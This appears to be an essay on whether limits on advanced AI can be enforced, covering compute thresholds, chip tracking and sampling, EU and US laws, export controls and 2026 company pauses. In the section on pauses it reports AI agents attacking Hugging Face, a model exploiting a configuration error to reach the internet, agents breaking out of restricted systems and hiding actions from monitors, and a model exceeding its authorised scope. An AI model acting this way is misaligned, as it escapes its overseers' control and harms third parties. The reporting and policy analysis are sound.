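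Self-modifying AGI more closely resembles nuclear technology, at least while developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, as they count fuel and visit reactors. However, AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Companies and armies also use AI for so many purposes that inspectors could learn a lot about their other work, a problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

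The incentive to build AGI is probably also greater than the incentive was in any of the successful cases. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, but private companies lead AI development and already earn money from each step towards AGI. AGI may also give no warning comparable to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and even after that the superpowers did not agree on the Baruch Plan.

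AI tools are the nearest equivalent to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Companies that would lose from a ban on self-modifying AGI could sell AI tools instead, as DuPont sold CFC substitutes. But refrigerators work about as well with a different coolant, whereas having to wait for human approval may make an AI much slower. A ban would resemble the Montreal Protocol more closely as AI tools get better at the work people want from AGI.

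Whether a restriction holds also depends on its form. A limit on large training runs would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty because inspectors would have something physical to track. A ban on AI that rewrites its own software would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, since a company could break it on computers it already owned without anyone outside noticing.

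## Whether limits on AI can be enforced now

Training an advanced AI takes data, skilled researchers, good methods and computing power. Governments would struggle to ration the first three, because people can copy data and methods, and researchers can move abroad. Computing power comes from physical chips that few companies can make, so most proposals to limit AI would limit chips or what people do with them.

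### Why governments would start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave four reasons for this choice. Officials can detect large collections of chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, anyone can count them, and a handful of firms control the supply. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those. TSMC depends on ASML's machines to print circuits onto the chips, and three firms supply almost all of the special memory the chips need.

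Large training runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's AI law applies, would need about 13,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to finish in 90 days, if each chip did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The chips and their cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 18 megawatts, as much as 15,000 American homes. The leading developers use far more than this.

But the supply of AI chips is becoming less concentrated. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes new export controls reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei's chips are generally weaker than Nvidia's, so the count overstates how far China has caught up. Still, a limit that relied only on Nvidia and TSMC would cover less of the world's computing each year.

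### How inspectors would check a limit

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Some methods for finding this out are in use, and others exist only as designs.

| Method | What it tells inspectors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Sellers keep records and some exports need licences, but no government is known to keep a full register |
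| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has developed optional software; Congress may make checks compulsory for some exports |
| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are there, and how a developer works | Officials check some exported chips, and outside evaluators work inside a few companies by invitation; there is no international inspectorate |
| Workload check | Whether chips are training a prohibited model | Research designs, untested at full scale |
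| Reporting | What developers say they have trained and what went wrong | Compulsory in the European Union and California |

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the computer. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. Someone who extracted the key could also answer from another machine.

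The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are practical. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) lists location trackers on some chips among the measures before Congress. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", in a warning quoted in the Townhall article. But Nvidia privately told the bill's sponsor that tracking was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. Nvidia's own software makes it hard to accept that a basic check is infeasible, though a determined smuggler might be able to defeat that software.

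Even a perfect location check would not reveal what a chip was doing. To find that out, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints, and ask the developer for records of the training that produced those weights. They would then repeat short stretches of that training to check that the records were genuine.

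The inspectors would not have to examine many chips. If a prohibited run occupied 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, however many chips the country had. If the run occupied 0.1%, the inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. But sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about, so it depends on the register and on catching smugglers.

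In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against serious attack. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies state that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI.

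A government could limit companies on its own territory with the tools it already has, because it can demand records, send inspectors, question employees and prosecute people who lie. Two rival governments could not trust each other's records in the same way, so they would need the untested methods. The United States could therefore cap domestic training runs fairly soon if it chose to, but it could not yet be confident that China was keeping to the same cap.

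### How quickly a limit loses its effect

A limit on training compute weakens as developers learn to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen close to threefold each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling about sixfold a year. The same month, MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up to a level of ability that others had already reached.

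If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln *r* years to fall a thousandfold. If regulators start with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the last column of the table gives the limit they would need two years later to keep out the same models.

| Yearly fall | Years for a thousandfold fall | Equivalent limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
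| 6 times | 3.9 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

If the computing power needed for a task fell a thousandfold, 13 chips could do what now takes 13,000. Thirteen chips fit in a cupboard, and they would go unmonitored even under the MIRI draft treaty, which has the strictest limits anyone has written out in detail.

The highest estimates may not apply to every limit. Developers who are catching up can use methods the leader has published and train on answers from the leader's models. If a limit took effect before anybody had built a dangerous model, developers would have no such model to copy. The lower estimates would then be a better guide, and progress might slow further because researchers need computing power to test new methods. This is a good reason to set a limit early. The highest estimates also come from a short period,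 and such fast progress may not last.

The gap between open and closed models leaves even less time. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by about four months. Suppose the United States ordered its leading companies to stop after they had built a model with some dangerous ability. If the gap stayed the same and open developers kept working, anyone could download a model with that ability about four months later.

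Regulators could lower the limit every year, but a limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover many universities and small companies, as well as many more models that are harmless. They could instead restrict research into better methods, as the MIRI team proposes, or use compute only to choose which developers to inspect. A fixed limit alone might be useful for two to six years. That could be enough time to prepare a defence or a better law, but far too little for a plan that depends on raising a more intelligent generation.

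### The laws in force

Lawmakers have adopted some of the same compute levels, but mostly to decide who has to disclose information.

| Law | Whom or what it covers | Main requirements | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the largest models | Officials can keep a model off the European market but cannot forbid its training |
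| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois laws on therapy and employment | Therapy providers and employers | No therapy by AI alone, no AI that discriminates in hiring | None; they restrict uses |
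| US export controls | Sellers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Licences for sales to China and some other countries | They can slow developers abroad but do not limit American ones |

The European law is the strictest of those that deal with safety. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Every developer must document how it trained and tested its model and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

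This gives developers a strong reason to reduce risks before they sell in Europe. But a company could train the same model, use it to speed up its own research, and sell it only outside Europe. Self-modifying AI might also do most of its damage before anyone sold it, so restricting sales could come too late to prevent that damage.

Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, but each developer writes its own plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that companies will submit one plan to officials and follow another, because Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law while keeping its own more detailed safety policy. The law is still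 useful because prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and employees who report dangers have some protection.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version largely follows California's approach of requiring disclosure. Illinois has gone further than either state in prohibiting some uses of AI, but its ban on automated therapy doesn't limit how capable the underlying model becomes.

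There is no federal limit on training. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. In November 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, were working on a bill called the FRONTIER Act. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a revised outline of the bill would set minimum federal safeguards and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective.

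#### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These controls limit AI development before anyone trains a model. But their purpose is to keep the United States ahead, so they apply to Chinese companies however cautious a company's plans are.

The government has also changed the controls repeatedly. A rule from the end of the Biden administration would have extended them to countries around the world, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China a fairly powerful chip, the H200, under licence. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling it there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

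Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling any. Kasanmascheff explains that since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China. A data centre may also need a licence to start supplying that computing power from chips it already has. Officials enforcing this rule have to find out who the customers are as well as where the chips are.

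Three further bills gained support after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes all three:

- The Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling, and includes the disputed tracking requirement.
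- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports. In the House version, Congress would have 30 days to block certain licences.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland thought this greatly increased their chances, but they were not yet law. If the tracking requirement passes, it will create part of the system that a later safety agreement would need. The Match Act could hinder such an agreement by making China less willing to admit American inspectors and giving it more reason to develop its own equipment.

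### Pauses and promises in 2026

No law stopped AI companies, so they decided for themselves when to hold back. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported.

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, added that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

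OpenAI had a more immediate reason to slow down after July, when agents it was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, according to iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security*. It kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August.

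Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the plan's three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

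Eight days later, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

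OpenAI decided by itself when the system was safe enough. In a separate review earlier in 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

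In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company confirmed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

#### The accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that its safety commitments are voluntary and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord is therefore unrelated to the campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

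At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor could reveal a company's failures, but the accord carries no legal penalty for them and does not limit what anyone may train.

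Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed in late September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week was to advance the dialogue. None of the announced plans would limit either country's AI, but they could help indirectly, because officials who have agreed on how to test a model would find it easier to agree on which results should stop its release.

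#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

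Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. It could still use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, which Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* puts at 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters a great deal if AI becomes good at building its successors. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation and makes no progress on capabilities during the wait. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations per year by about 10%, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by 43%. If AI shortened the work to 10 days, the company could build 15 generations a year with a 14-day wait, but fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep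 working with the previous model.

A waiting period is also easier to define than self-modification. Inspectors would need the date training finished and records of how the company then used the model. Separating safety work from capability work would be hard, since the same experiment can serve both.

Amodei's proposed law would go well beyond the existing ones. It would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies and the waiting period. It would also restrict the most capable models directly, either by limiting computing power or by forbidding companies to train and deploy models above a given level of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second method, according to UA.News' longer Chinese version, and would let a regulator set the levels. He still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian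 states might get ahead.

OpenAI answered within hours. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggested tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which would make different companies' models hard to compare. The Chinese UA.News article also notes that OpenAI did not specify what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

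### What voluntary restraint achieved

The companies can fairly claim to have given something up. OpenAI held back a finished model, and it says its September pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei thinks this used up much of a lead of several months. These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible. Amodei's explanation is that responsible behaviour attracts good researchers, so rivals copy it to compete for them.

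Sceptics see this as closer to ordinary caution and good publicity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing, and the essay appeared 11 days after trading began. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. The blog's author accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

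Outside checks are not yet strong enough to settle whether limits on AI can be enforced now. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and METR's findings on Anthropic's accelerating research came from that kind of access. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks companies have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

The length of the pauses is evidence against the more generous reading. Of the three interruptions to training that the companies announced, one lasted 11 days, another lasted two weeks, and the third was planned to last at least six weeks. All are shorter than the four months by which open models trail the leaders, and much shorter than the six months or so that the MIRI team estimates a Chinese company would need to catch up. The companies could therefore expect to keep their positions. Mythos is the best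 counterexample, but Anthropic was delaying a release, and could keep using and improving the model internally.

No company has yet shown that it would pause long enough to fall behind, and Anthropic's February policy suggests that Anthropic would not. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed in the same year. A company moving at that speed could pause for six weeks and still make more progress that year than it would have at its old pace.

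A pause by one company achieves little, so a report that Fudan University summarises recommends that laboratories in several countries pause at the same time, with effective verification. But companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Congress could remove that obstacle fairly easily by authorising such agreements or imposing the slowdown itself.

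Some critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules to keep out smaller competitors. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. A law could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, though Amodei has not said where he would set the cutoff.

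The companies' demand for binding rules is at least consistent with their behaviour. OpenAI says it cannot tell whether its competitors keep to comparable standards, so it takes a risk whenever it pauses. Inspectors with legal powers could give all the American companies that information without any new chip technology. In early December 2026, however, the measures closest to becoming law would restrict what Nvidia and ASML sell to China but would not limit what American companies train.
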